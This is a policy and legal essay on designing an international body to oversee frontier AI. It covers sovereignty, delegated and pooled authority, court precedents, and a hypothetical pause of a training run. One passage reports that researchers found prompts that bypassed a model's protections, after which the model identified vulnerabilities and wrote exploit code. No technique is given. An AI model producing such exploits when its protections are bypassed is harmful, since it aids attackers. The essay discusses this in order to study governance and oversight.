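# Designing an International Authority for Frontier AI: Sovereignty, Delegated Power and Administrative Capacity

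## The call for an international AI institution and the terms of the debate

On 21 September 2026 Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at United Nations headquarters in New York. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and those in development that would surpass them. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build these systems, and no worldwide organisation has legal power over how they do it. Stubb, Støre and the other leaders who signed the appeal want UN member states to look into creating one, but they left open what powers it would have.

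The official text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), is one page long and makes three requests. The signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. They want governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and give countries in every region access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They also want UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI systems cross agreed capability thresholds.

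Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA sends inspectors into nuclear plants to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. The text does not commit anyone to similar inspections. It is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds, as the Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Although the text uses the word "mandatory", the signatories address that request to companies and name no law that would compel them to comply. An institution with only the listed functions could verify that a model had crossed a threshold and call a meeting, but it would have no power to stop the developer.

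Press reports disagree about how many countries signed, largely because the list kept growing. The launch list has 22 names but covers 20 countries, because two of the names are Finnish (the president and the prime minister) and one is Ursula von der Leyen, head of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Stubb's office also gave the figure of 20 in its announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The Dutch government's version from the next day listed 21 countries and the Commission, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). By November, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, was citing 32 states and the Commission, according to *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*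 (Head Topics).

France, the United Kingdom, the United States and China appear on neither September list. French President Emmanuel Macron later gathered signatures for a separate Paris Call. The absence of the United States and China matters most. Few of the governments that signed have jurisdiction over a leading frontier developer, so they were mostly asking for oversight of companies that other states control.

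António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, welcomed the initiative on the day of its launch, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026). On 23 November, at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, he asked member states to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The framework would include coordinated testing, baseline transparency requirements and independent evaluation of frontier models, according to UA.News' *UN Secretary-General Guterres calls for discussing global AI safety rules*.

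The proposal is legally modest. Gill had explained before the summit that the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation, but a structure on which countries could build their own safety infrastructure. One reason he wanted it was that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. The summit closed with an appeal for states to do no more than "begin discussions", as dpa-AFX reported in *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will inherit the deadline.

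In September, 128 of the 194 speakers in the General Assembly's annual debate raised AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). They do not necessarily want the same thing, and the US government's science adviser warned that same week against any drift toward global governance.

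### Who holds authority now

National governments already have authority over frontier AI, and in June 2026 the US government used it to restrict access to two models from the US company Anthropic. The company had released them on 9 June as versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong protections against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer protections and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive requiring it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg's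 *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

The directive did not cover US citizens, but they lost access too. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as the company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. The controls lasted 18 days, until 30 June, and general access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 slightly earlier, after government approval on 26 June.

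A decision in Washington could affect a user in Utrecht because of how companies supply these models. Customers of Fable 5 never hold a copy of it. They send requests over the internet to a service that Anthropic controls, and Anthropic must obey US law. Whoever can give orders to the company can therefore close the service to customers anywhere. The same order would have achieved much less against a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) anyone can download, because copies on other people's machines keep running whatever the developer is told to do.

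Members of the Dutch parliament asked their government whether European users had lost a frontier model purely through a domestic US decision, without any European say or means of appeal. State secretary Aerdts (2026) answered yes and added that the loss had affected all users. Macron, who was hosting the G7 summit of large industrial democracies that week, was glad that US officials saw the danger in frontier models but called their response "strictly nationalist" (AP, *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI*, 2026). He asked the other democracies to cooperate on regulation and promised more money for France's own AI industry in case they did not.

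Those two reactions are in tension. An episode like the one in June strengthens the case for an international institution, but also gives governments a reason to invest in their own AI capacity so that they do not need one. Many observers fear that national computing infrastructure, domestically trained models and separate regulatory regimes will make coordination between states harder. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (2026), from the foundation ICT4Peace, discusses this concern.

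Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the US government was right about the risk. Researchers at Amazon had found prompts that got around Fable 5's protections. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could reproduce the exploit code. This account comes from Anthropic, the company subject to the order, which also says the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but objected that this decision was made without a transparent statutory process grounded in technical facts. It also pointed out that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on such a finding.

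Anthropic and the US government settled the matter between them. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but flags more harmless coding requests, and it offered US agencies expanded early access to future models. Customers in other countries regained access to a slightly different product, and their own governments had no part in setting the terms.

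### The terms

Sovereignty is a state's supreme legal authority in its territory and its freedom from any outside authority it has not accepted. According to UA.News, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed at the Bridgetown summit that a government should be able to urgently cut off access to an AI model. Barbados can make such a law for its own territory, but it cannot order a laboratory in California to stop training the model.

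States delegate when they give an international body conditional authority to decide or act for them. European Union members, for example, have delegated control of large mergers to the European Commission. In 2019 the Commission blocked Siemens and Alstom from combining their rail businesses, although the German and French governments both wanted the merger.

In pooling, states make a decision jointly, by a vote that can bind those who lose. In September 2015, EU ministers voted to relocate asylum seekers among the member countries, over the opposition of Hungary, Slovakia, the Czech Republic and Romania. The decision legally bound those four too, but Hungary never took in anyone under it. One organisation can combine delegation with pooling, as the EU does.

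Guterres heads the UN secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff. He can propose a framework for AI risk and set a deadline for it, but only the member states can adopt it.

A compute threshold is an amount of computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), above which a rule applies to training an AI system. The AI Act that the European Union passed in 2024 set one at 10^25 FLOP. Above that line the law presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and its developer takes on extra duties unless it can rebut the presumption. A common approximation for the computation that training consumes is

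C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) and D the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the EU's line. A developer can do this sum before training starts. The signatories of the Call for Control wrote instead of capability thresholds, and to learn whether a model has crossed one of those, somebody has to test it.

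The remaining terms describe what an international body may do. Advisory power lets a body study, report, recommend and convene, but no one has a legal duty to follow its advice. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, assesses the science, and governments are free to act on its findings or not. Treaty-based power lets a body check and report on duties that states have already accepted in a treaty. IAEA inspectors who visit a reactor are checking commitments that the state made, in most cases under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and the agency cannot add new ones. Delegated power lets a body take new decisions that bind members without their further consent. The UN Security Council used this power in September 2001 when it ordered every UN member to criminalise the financing of terrorism, a duty that most of them had not accepted in any treaty.

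Treaty-based and delegated power both rest on a treaty, since the Security Council's authority comes from the UN Charter just as the inspectors' comes from agreements that states have signed. But only a body with delegated power can create new duties for its members, including duties that a member argued and voted against. Under treaty-based power, a member knows its obligations when it joins, and they change only if it agrees to an amendment.

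Suppose a model in training crosses an agreed danger threshold and the host government does not want to stop it. An international body with advisory power could publish what it knew and convene states. With treaty-based power, it could determine whether the host had breached the treaty, provided the treaty contained a relevant duty. With delegated power, it could order the host to halt the training, and the host would be legally bound to obey. The June directive is a poor guide to this situation because the host government there wanted to act, and it restricted the use of finished models without ordering anyone to stop training.

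The wording of the Call for Control is compatible with all three kinds of power. Convening states is an advisory function. Verification presupposes treaty duties, or at least commitments that states have made. Standards could be recommendations or rules that bind members as soon as the body adopts them, and the signatories did not say which. Two governments could therefore support the sentence in good faith even if one expected an expert panel and the other a regulator.

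Three questions have to be answered before anyone can choose a design. The first is whether a body can have authority without sovereignty, since it would have no territory, police or taxes of its own and would be instructing states that have all three. The second is whether people could run it. In June a model was withdrawn only three days after its release, and the technical dispute that followed depended on evidence that few civil services could have assessed for themselves. The third is which kind of power suits which job, because a body needs much less power to report an incident than to stop a training run.

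## Deciding what the body has to do

The UN Secretary-General's advisers on AI published an interim report in December 2023 that started with functions and left the institution for later. According to the UN's summary (2023), the functions included watching for emerging risks and helping countries share data, computing capacity and talent. A designer of a frontier AI body can work in the same order, because the jobs governments might give it differ enormously in how much they intrude on a state's affairs. The table lists seven, from least to most intrusive. The speeds are rough estimates.

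| Job | What the body must know | Whom it must bind | How fast it must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess evidence | Published research and whatever test results developers share | Nobody | Months |
| Set standards | Which tests and precautions work | Nobody, if the standards are voluntary; otherwise states | Months, with frequent revision |
| Receive incident reports | What went wrong, in which system, and who else is exposed | States, which must make developers report | Hours to days |
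| Verify declarations | Where the large clusters of AI chips are and what they are running | States, which must admit inspectors or monitoring equipment | Weeks; days if there is a suspicion |
| Approve training runs | The developer's plans, expected risks and security | Developers, through the host state | Weeks, before training starts |
| Order a pause | Test results from a model still in training | The host state and, through it, the developer | Days |
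| Own or operate facilities | Everything a developer knows | Its own staff and, if it is to have a monopoly, every state | Continuously |

Assessing evidence requires almost nothing of states, but it is slow. According to *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), 234 scientists from 66 states wrote a recent climate assessment, drawing on 14,000 papers. In 2023, there was far less research on the risks of advanced AI. Standards can influence states even when they are legally voluntary. For example, many states outside the Financial Action Task Force follow its rules against money laundering because doing so is in their interest.

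Incident reporting needs speed more than power. Under a 1986 convention, a state must promptly notify others of a nuclear accident whose radiation could cross its borders. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, list that convention among the promising precedents that AI proposals had not yet used.

Verification is the first job that gives outsiders access to a state's facilities, or at least to its chips. One idea is for an auditor to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A late response may mean that a chip is being used for an undeclared training run, but the check doesn't reveal the content of the work. Most such methods are unfinished. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the main international proposals depend on tools that do not yet exist in a form fit for governance, such as metering built into chips and cryptographic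 proof that a training run complied with the rules.

A training run that needs approval cannot start until the body grants it, whereas one that the developer only has to declare goes ahead unless someone objects. A pause order is harder to carry out than a refusal to approve, because the developer has already spent money on the run and may be only weeks from finishing. If an international body ran the only permitted facility, it would have no developer to instruct, but every state would have to ban such training elsewhere. In 1946 the United States proposed an Atomic Development Authority with that kind of monopoly over dangerous nuclear activities.

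### Breaking a mandate into grants of power

A phrase like "an IAEA for AI" covers several of these jobs at once, and a government may accept some and reject others. Bradley and Kelley (2008), in *The Concept of International Delegation*, offer a way to separate them. They count a grant of authority as delegation even if the body's decisions bind nobody. They distinguish eight types, to which an AI example can be added in each case:

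- **Legislative:** making or amending treaties, or issuing binding directives, such as an order to pause training.
- **Regulatory:** filling gaps in existing obligations, for instance by revising a compute threshold in a technical annex.
- **Monitoring and enforcement:** checking compliance and putting pressure on states that fall short.
- **Adjudicative:** deciding a dispute, with or without binding effect, such as whether a host state broke the treaty.
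- **Agenda-setting:** formally putting a matter before states, as when a body convenes them after a model crosses a threshold.
- **Research and advice:** gathering information and issuing recommendations.
- **Policy implementation:** spending money and running programmes, including a shared computing facility.
- **Redelegation:** passing authority on, for example to national institutes that test models.

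Grants also differ in their legal effect and in how independent they make the body. Legal effect depends on whether a decision binds states and whether anyone can enforce it. Judgments of the International Court of Justice bind the parties, but when Bradley and Kelley wrote, the Security Council had never enforced one. Independence depends on how precise the mandate is, who oversees the body, how it votes, where its money comes from and how easily members can leave.

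States can also give different powers to different organs. The treaty banning chemical weapons created a conference of all members, a smaller executive council and a technical secretariat. An AI treaty could let its secretariat inspect data centres but allow only a council of governments to order a pause.

Under this typology, the kind of power the body needs for a pause also depends on how the treaty is written. If the treaty forbids training beyond a defined threshold, the body needs only the authority to determine that a model has crossed it, but if the treaty leaves the response open, the body needs delegated legislative power.

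States delegate some powers much more readily than others. Koremenos (2008), in *When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?*, found that almost half of international agreements delegate something, most often the settling of disputes. Guzman and Landsidle (2008), in *The Myth of International Delegation*, argued that meaningful delegations of sovereignty are extremely rare and that states hedge them carefully. The two claims are compatible because a state that agrees to send disputes to arbitration is delegating, but may give up very little sovereignty. Giving an international body the power to approve or pause training runs would be a meaningful delegation of the kind that Guzman and Landsidle describe as rare.

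### How the main proposals divide the work

Ho and colleagues grouped eight functions into four institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the evidence. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or buy advanced systems and spread access to them, and an AI Safety Project would do technical research. Their definition of monitoring includes audits and licences, so it could cover approving training runs. But the eight functions do not include receiving incident reports or ordering a pause. They also saw strict monitoring of rival powers as a more distant prospect.

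Maas and Villalobos reviewed 49 proposals and sorted them into seven models. Many proposals gave the international body intrusive powers. The campaign group PauseAI wanted an agency that would approve training runs above a certain size. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy proposed a watchdog with authority to halt unlawful attempts to build human-level AI, and Miotti proposed a consortium that would run the world's only advanced AI facility. In 2013, Wilson had suggested that a panel of experts decide whether research gave reasonable grounds for concern. If it did, states would have to regulate or temporarily prohibit it. Few proposals covered emergency response, such as who would raise the alarm and coordinate governments in the first days of a crisis.

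*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes the most detailed division of labour. National regulators would assess risks before large training runs, eventually approve the runs, and halt any that broke the rules. An International AI Agency would write common standards, monitor compliance and promote access to the technology. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. A partnership between the US government, its allies and companies would eventually carry out the frontier training runs.

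Belfield's agency could report that a national regulator had failed to stop a dangerous run, but it could not step in to stop the run. He thought the agency would more likely consist of US allies, without China.

ICT4Peace takes its model from banking. After the financial crisis of 2008, governments agreed on shared standards for banks whose failure would endanger the global system and left other banking rules to each country. The foundation proposes three layers for AI:

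- a narrow binding agreement on loss of control and on biological, cyber or military misuse, covering only systems trained with about 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP that also show capabilities well beyond earlier models
- voluntary cooperation on testing methods and the format of incident reports
- national discretion over everything else

A UN scientific panel would review the threshold on a fixed schedule. The foundation does not say who would inspect a data centre or order a developer to stop, so its binding layer sets duties but assigns no body to apply them. It also names no penalty for a host government that declines to act, whereas under Belfield's scheme such a government could lose access to advanced chips.

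### Choosing the least power that does the job

The usual rule is to give a body the least power it needs to do its job. Ho and colleagues note that agreement becomes harder to reach as monitoring becomes more intrusive, and a narrow power is also harder to abuse. The UN's advisers leaned the same way in their final report, proposing what the UN (2024) announcement called a "distributed architecture". They recommended a network of training centres, a global fund and an AI office whose role in that network would be to connect existing centres.

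Both halves of the rule matter equally, though it is often mistaken for a preference for weak bodies. An expert panel can assess evidence without power over anyone. Voluntary incident reporting will probably miss the most embarrassing incidents, so a treaty needs to make reporting a duty. A recommendation to stop a training run is inadequate by definition when the host government does not want to stop it.

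A weak body can also take the place of a stronger one. Radoslav Dimitrov, who studies environmental politics, described on the Ecopolitics Podcast how governments use what he calls empty institutions. When someone demands real policy, they point to the body they have already created and say nothing more is necessary. The UN Forum on Forests may be an example. Governments set it up in 2000 after failing for a decade to agree on a forest convention, and there is still none.

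Defenders of a modest start reply that a body's powers can expand over time. Belfield points out that the IAEA's first safeguards applied only to research reactors and small power reactors. Its inspectors now have far wider access. Even the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would begin with transparency measures and build up to its full restrictions.

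The IAEA took decades to grow, though. The agency dates from 1957, its first safeguards document from 1961, the Non-Proliferation Treaty from 1968 and the protocol that widened inspectors' access from 1997. Governments may not have that long with AI. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes how they could lose the ability to restrain its development even if they later wanted to. It considers a regime that would track chip production closely so that new chips went only to monitored data centres.

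That detail suggests which powers can wait. If states are willing, they can amend the treaty later to let the body order a pause, but they cannot easily reconstruct where several years' worth of untracked chips went. Starting with both advice and chip tracking therefore keeps stronger powers available, which starting with advice alone may not. Founders can also reduce the risk of creating a body with no real power by setting a date in the treaty on which members must vote on further powers.

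### The test case

Suppose that a company is training a model with a planned total of 10^27 FLOP, the top of the range that ICT4Peace suggests. The length of the run is

t = F ÷ (n × p × u)

where F is the total computation, n the number of chips, p the peak speed of each chip and u the share of that speed achieved in practice. With 300,000 chips, a peak of 10^15 operations a second and a share of 40 per cent, the cluster performs about 10^25 FLOP a day. The run takes 96 days and passes 10^26 FLOP on the tenth.

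On day 48 the company tests a saved copy of the model and finds that it can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. The member states of an international body had agreed to treat that capability as a danger threshold. The host government fears a rival will overtake it, disputes the test and wants training to continue.

The company's staff learn of the crossing first. The host government learns of it if its law requires tests during training, which Belfield recommends, and the international body probably learns last. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) lists four events that would trigger closer scrutiny: computing patterns that do not match what a developer declared, credible outside reports of improper deployment, missed reports, and a training run above an agreed amount of computation. In this case the developer has declared its run and deployed nothing. The amount of computation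 would draw attention to the run from the start, but would not reveal what happened on day 48. The body therefore depends on a whistleblower unless someone has a duty to test the model during training and report the result.

*Who can order a pause?* The company can stop at once, and the host government can compel it to. Other governments have no authority over the company, although they may control something it needs. Ramiah and colleagues have proposed a "Global Compute Pause Button" with caps on computation, chip registries and licences for chips, but the proposal relies on the same unfinished technology as the other verification schemes. An international body would need delegated power to order a pause.

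The process might take 31 days, with a week for the report to reach the body, two weeks for independent testers to repeat the experiment, a week for governments to meet and three days for the host to pass on the order. By then it is day 79, and the model has received a further 3 × 10^26 FLOP of training. The members could instead require a provisional pause while the testers work. The company could later resume from its saved copy, but at a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the idle cluster would cost about $14 million a day. Someone would also have to guard the saved copy against theft.

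After a refusal, the body could publish its findings, and its members could impose sanctions. Belfield's sanction, cutting off advanced chips, works because chips go out of date within months or years and a developer must keep buying new ones. But this company already has the chips it needs for the remaining 48 days of training. If the host is the United States, the other members would also have to withhold chips from the country whose companies design most of them.

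## Finding a source of authority for a body that is not sovereign

To halt the training run in the test case, an international body would have to give the host government an order. Some political philosophers have long argued that only a sovereign can give such an order. Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". In his view, people keep agreements because they fear a power that can punish them, and kings have no such power above them. The English legal philosopher John Austin made the argument stricter in 1832 by defining law as the command of a sovereign who can punish disobedience. He defined a sovereign as a person or group whom most of a society habitually obeys and who habitually obeys nobody else. States have no such sovereign above them, so Austin classed international law as a kind of morality.

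If Hobbes and Austin were right that binding authority requires force, governments would have only two options for frontier AI. They could create a body without force of its own, which could only advise even if its decisions were called binding, or one with enough force to compel the United States or China, which would be a world state that neither country would accept.

Austin's definition has trouble even within a single country. H. L. A. Hart pointed out in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that it fits a gunman robbing a bank almost as well as it fits a government. Much of the law contains no threat and sets out how to make a valid will, contract or statute. A new monarch's first decree is also law at once, before anybody has formed a habit of obeying her. Hart concluded that officials treat the decree as law because they accept a rule about who may legislate. States can accept such rules too,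 including a rule that a council's vote settles a question. Hart admitted that international law had no legislature, no courts with compulsory jurisdiction and no organised system of punishment, but he thought this made it a simpler kind of law rather than a kind of morality.

Political scientists apply a similar idea to international organisations. *Delegation and pooling in international organizations* (Hooghe and Marks, 2014) uses David Lake's definition of authority as a bargain in which a governor provides order and the governed comply with the rules that produce it. States sometimes break those rules, but drivers also break speed limits, and the limits still have authority. The comparison is imperfect because a driver who speeds past a camera expects a fine, whereas a powerful state that ignores an international order may face no penalty. Hobbes's argument is still a good warning about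 obedience, but it does not show that authority without force is impossible.

### Large powers within fixed limits

In 1947, some American campaigners wanted a world government that could prevent nuclear war. One of them, Thomas Finletter, proposed a limited version with only the powers needed to stop war. The international lawyer Herbert Briggs thought Finletter had unknowingly described a world state. In *The Problem of World Government* (Briggs, 1947), he argued that an entity is legally a state if it has the competence to define the limits of its own authority, however few powers it uses. The legal alternative was an international government whose authority was "conferred and delimited by treaty".

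States can decide the extent of their own powers, which lawyers often call competence to set their own competence. Iceland has fewer than half a million people and no army, but its parliament can decide tomorrow to regulate something it has never regulated before. The European Commission can block large mergers, but it cannot give itself the power to run schools. Even the UN Security Council holds its powers under a Charter that it cannot amend.

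A body can therefore hold very large powers without being sovereign. Suppose a treaty said that an AI council could halt any training run above 10^27 FLOP that had crossed a danger threshold, and that only the member states could change this mandate. The council could stop a project worth billions of dollars, but it would have no authority over chip factories, search engines or armies. A body with much weaker powers would be closer to a state in Briggs's sense if it could decide for itself what counted as "frontier AI", because it could then extend its authority to any software it liked.

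The limits in a treaty still need interpreting. If the council claimed that a run of 9 × 10^26 FLOP fell within its mandate because the developer had split one project into two, it would be judging the extent of its own power. International organs routinely do this, at least provisionally. The founders could give members a right to take such disputes to a court, so that the council would not have the final say.

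Governments also have reason to worry that the body's powers will slowly expand. Briggs expected international organisations to gradually acquire authority that nobody had delegated to them, and he welcomed it. His example was a dispute between the Soviet Union and Iran, which the Security Council kept on its agenda although both states had asked it to drop the case. That hope is hard to reconcile with his definition. If a body can gain powers that its members never granted, the treaty limits are weaker than they appear when the treaty is signed.

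### What the international courts have decided

Briggs's distinction shows that a non-sovereign body can, in theory, have strong powers. In law, three decisions by international courts establish that states can bind themselves, that a body they create can have its own legal rights, and that its powers are limited to its mandate.

The case on whether a state can bind itself by treaty began on 21 March 1921, when the steamship *Wimbledon* reached Germany's Kiel Canal with 4,200 tons of munitions for the Polish naval base at Danzig. Poland and Russia had not yet made a final peace, and Germany turned the ship away under its neutrality rules. But in the Treaty of Versailles, Germany had agreed to keep the canal open to the ships of all nations at peace with it. Germany argued that it could not have signed away its rights as a neutral, because they were an essential part of its sovereignty.

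The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled against Germany in *Case of the S.S. "Wimbledon"* (1923). The judges accepted that a treaty restricts how a state may exercise its sovereign rights but refused to see this as giving up sovereignty, since "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty." A government that accepts a duty to halt dangerous training runs is using its sovereignty in the same way and cannot later cite that sovereignty as a reason to ignore the duty.

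*Clinching the Concept of Sovereignty*, a later article on the judgment, describes this reasoning as a way around the tension between sovereignty and binding rules. That is fair, because the court explained how a state can become bound by a duty, but not why it should remain bound after changing its mind. The facts were also a strange basis for a principle about free choice, because Germany had signed the Treaty of Versailles under threat of renewed war.

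The judgment shows treaty drafters the risk of vague wording. Where the text left real doubt, the judges were prepared to read a limit on sovereignty narrowly, though not against its plain terms. The International Court of Justice, which replaced the earlier court in 1946, has since been less willing to start from a narrow reading. In a 2009 case about a river between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, it held that limits on sovereignty should not be presumed, but that treaties containing them need no special restrictive reading. Vague wording would still help a host that did not want to stop a training run. If an AI treaty covered "training" without defining it, the host could argue that the second half of the run only refined an existing model.

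In September 1948, an extremist group in Jerusalem murdered Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine. The UN wanted compensation from Israel, which was not yet a member, but nothing in the Charter expressly allowed the organisation to bring a claim for harm to its staff. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the UN could bring such a claim, and the Court answered in *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949).

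The judges inferred from the UN's functions that its members must have meant it to have legal personality, which is the capacity to hold rights and duties and to bring its own claims. The members had given it tasks that it could not carry out if 58 or more foreign ministries had to act together each time. The judges added that this did not make the UN a state, let alone a "super-State". A state has every right and duty that international law recognises, while an organisation has only those that follow from its purposes and functions. These can include implied powers, which the founding treaty does not mention but which are essential to the organisation's duties.

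The opinion would fill some gaps in an AI body's treaty. If guards at a data centre injured an inspector, the body could probably claim compensation from the host even if the treaty didn't provide for it. It could probably also hire outside laboratories to repeat a test. An implied power to halt training would be much harder to defend, because the body can verify that a model has crossed a threshold without halting its training. One of the dissenting judges, Green Hackworth, objected even to the modest power at issue in 1949, because he thought implied powers should derive only from powers the members had expressly granted.

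The court also allowed the UN to bring claims against governments that were not members. *Jural Personality of the United Nations*, a comment in a law journal, noted that this went beyond the Charter's articles on the organisation's legal status. The judges justified it on the ground that the UN's founders represented the vast majority of states. An AI body set up by thirty or so governments, without the United States and China, could not count on the same treatment.

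The limits of implied powers became clearer in 1996. In 1993 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) had voted to ask the International Court of Justice whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful, given the effects on health and the environment. The United Nations' summary, *Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996*, records that the court found, by eleven votes to three, that it could not answer.

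In *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the International Court of Justice accepted that the WHO may deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons, but held that the legality of their use was outside its mandate. The WHO would have to treat the same injuries whether or not an attack was lawful, and none of the functions in its constitution depended on whether it was. The judges relied on the principle of speciality: states have general competence, whereas an organisation has only the powers its members gave it for a particular purpose. The WHO's members had argued that prevention was the only treatment, because no health service could cope with a nuclear attack. The judges replied that the WHO could take only preventive steps that fell within its listed functions. The members had voted for the request by the required majority, but a valid voting procedure cannot authorise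 an act outside the organisation's mandate.

A frontier AI body might make the same argument about prevention. Its experts could reasonably say that nobody can repair the damage after a catastrophe, so they must be able to stop the training. After the WHO opinion, the founders would be unwise to rely on that argument, however ambitious the purposes in the preamble. They should include the power to order a pause in the list of functions. The opinion also limits what states can achieve by building on existing mechanisms, as the Call for Control asks them to do. The International Telecommunication Union could work on technical standards for AI, but a majority of its members could not give it the power to close a data centre just by voting.

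Speciality also allows a body wide powers within its assigned functions. The 1996 opinion quotes an earlier ruling on the European Commission of the Danube, which several powers had set up in 1856. That commission made shipping rules for the lower river, charged tolls and fined captains, even though the river ran through Romania. The judges held that the commission had only the functions in its statute but could exercise them to their full extent, except where the statute restricted them.

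### Authority that comes from expertise and office

Legal authority is only part of why people follow an international organisation. In *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999), Barnett and Finnemore examined whether these organisations do what their creators intend. They found two sources of authority that do not depend on a fresh grant from states. The first is office, because people defer to officials who apply general rules impersonally, much as they defer to a judge. The second is control over expertise and information.

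The UN's refugee agency shows how both work. Its staff help decide who counts as a refugee, and governments and charities use these classifications when they decide whom to protect. An AI body that defined a "dangerous capability" could have similar influence. In the test case, it might announce that the model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. No one would have a legal duty to respond, but insurers might withdraw cover, customers might cancel contracts and the host's legislators might ask questions.

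This kind of authority is easier to obtain than authority granted by treaty, but also easier to lose. It depends on others believing that the body knows more than they do, or at least is more honest. In frontier AI, the developer usually knows the most. If the host government's scientists dispute the test and the body has never had access to the model, the body's opinion is just one among several.

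Expertise and office can also mislead the people who hold them. In *Rules for the World* (2004), Barnett and Finnemore argue that international organisations are bureaucracies with authority of their own, not mere instruments of states, and that they can become obsessed with their own rules. One of their cases is the 1994 genocide in Rwanda. UN officials were used to neutral peacekeeping with the consent of both sides, and at first they saw the killings as a breakdown in a civil war, in which peacekeepers should not intervene. An AI body with a fixed list of tests could similarly misjudge a model that was dangerous in a way the list did not cover.

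Völkerrechtsblog's *Reimagining Public Power* (2026) describes an unresolved split between legal scholars who see international organisations as instruments of state will and those who see them as independent subjects with their own authority. A designer does not have to settle that debate, but should distinguish legal power from the authority that comes with expertise. A respected panel of scientists cannot order a pause, and a council with the legal power to do so may have no staff who understand the test results.

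### How much authority states have granted

Few governments would sign an AI treaty just because it was legally possible, so the record of past grants of authority is useful. The most detailed measurements come from Liesbet Hooghe, Gary Marks and their colleagues. *From Scoring to Aggregation* (2017) scores 76 international organisations for each year of their existence between 1950 and 2010, and a later release of the data, *International authority* (2023), runs to 2019.

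They scored delegation and pooling separately. Both scores cover six kinds of decision: admitting members, suspending them, amending the founding treaty, setting the budget, dealing with members that do not pay, and making policy. For delegation, they estimated how large a part bodies independent of governments play in proposing decisions, making them and judging disputes. Each part gets a score between 0 and 1, and for each kind of decision

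delegation = (proposing + deciding + judging) ÷ 3

The organisation's overall score is the average across the six. For pooling, they started from the voting rule among governments. A decision that a single state can take alone scores 0, unanimity 0.33, a supermajority 0.66 and a simple majority 1. They then reduced the score if the decision did not fully bind members or if national authorities had to ratify it:

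pooling = voting rule × binding force × ratification

The overall figure averages this across the six kinds of decision and the stages of proposing and deciding. The table applies the researchers' weights to four possible rules for the final decision to pause a training run.

| Rule for ordering a pause | Pooling score | Could an unwilling host avoid the duty? |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous vote, fully binding | 0.33 × 1 × 1 = 0.33 | Yes, by voting against |
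| Two-thirds vote, fully binding | 0.66 × 1 × 1 = 0.66 | No |
| Two-thirds vote, binding only on states that ratify | 0.66 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.33 | Yes, by not ratifying |
| Simple majority, recommendation only | 1 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 | There would be no duty |

Existing organisations combine delegation and pooling in very different ways. The International Maritime Organization, which sets safety and pollution standards for shipping, is in the top tenth for pooling. Its member governments decide by simple majority on regulations, conventions and the budget. Conventions then need ratification by two-thirds of the members, but since 1972 the organisation has also used tacit consent, under which a state is taken to have ratified a change unless it objects within a set time. But delegation is weak, and the staff of about 300 mostly provide secretarial support to committees of governments.

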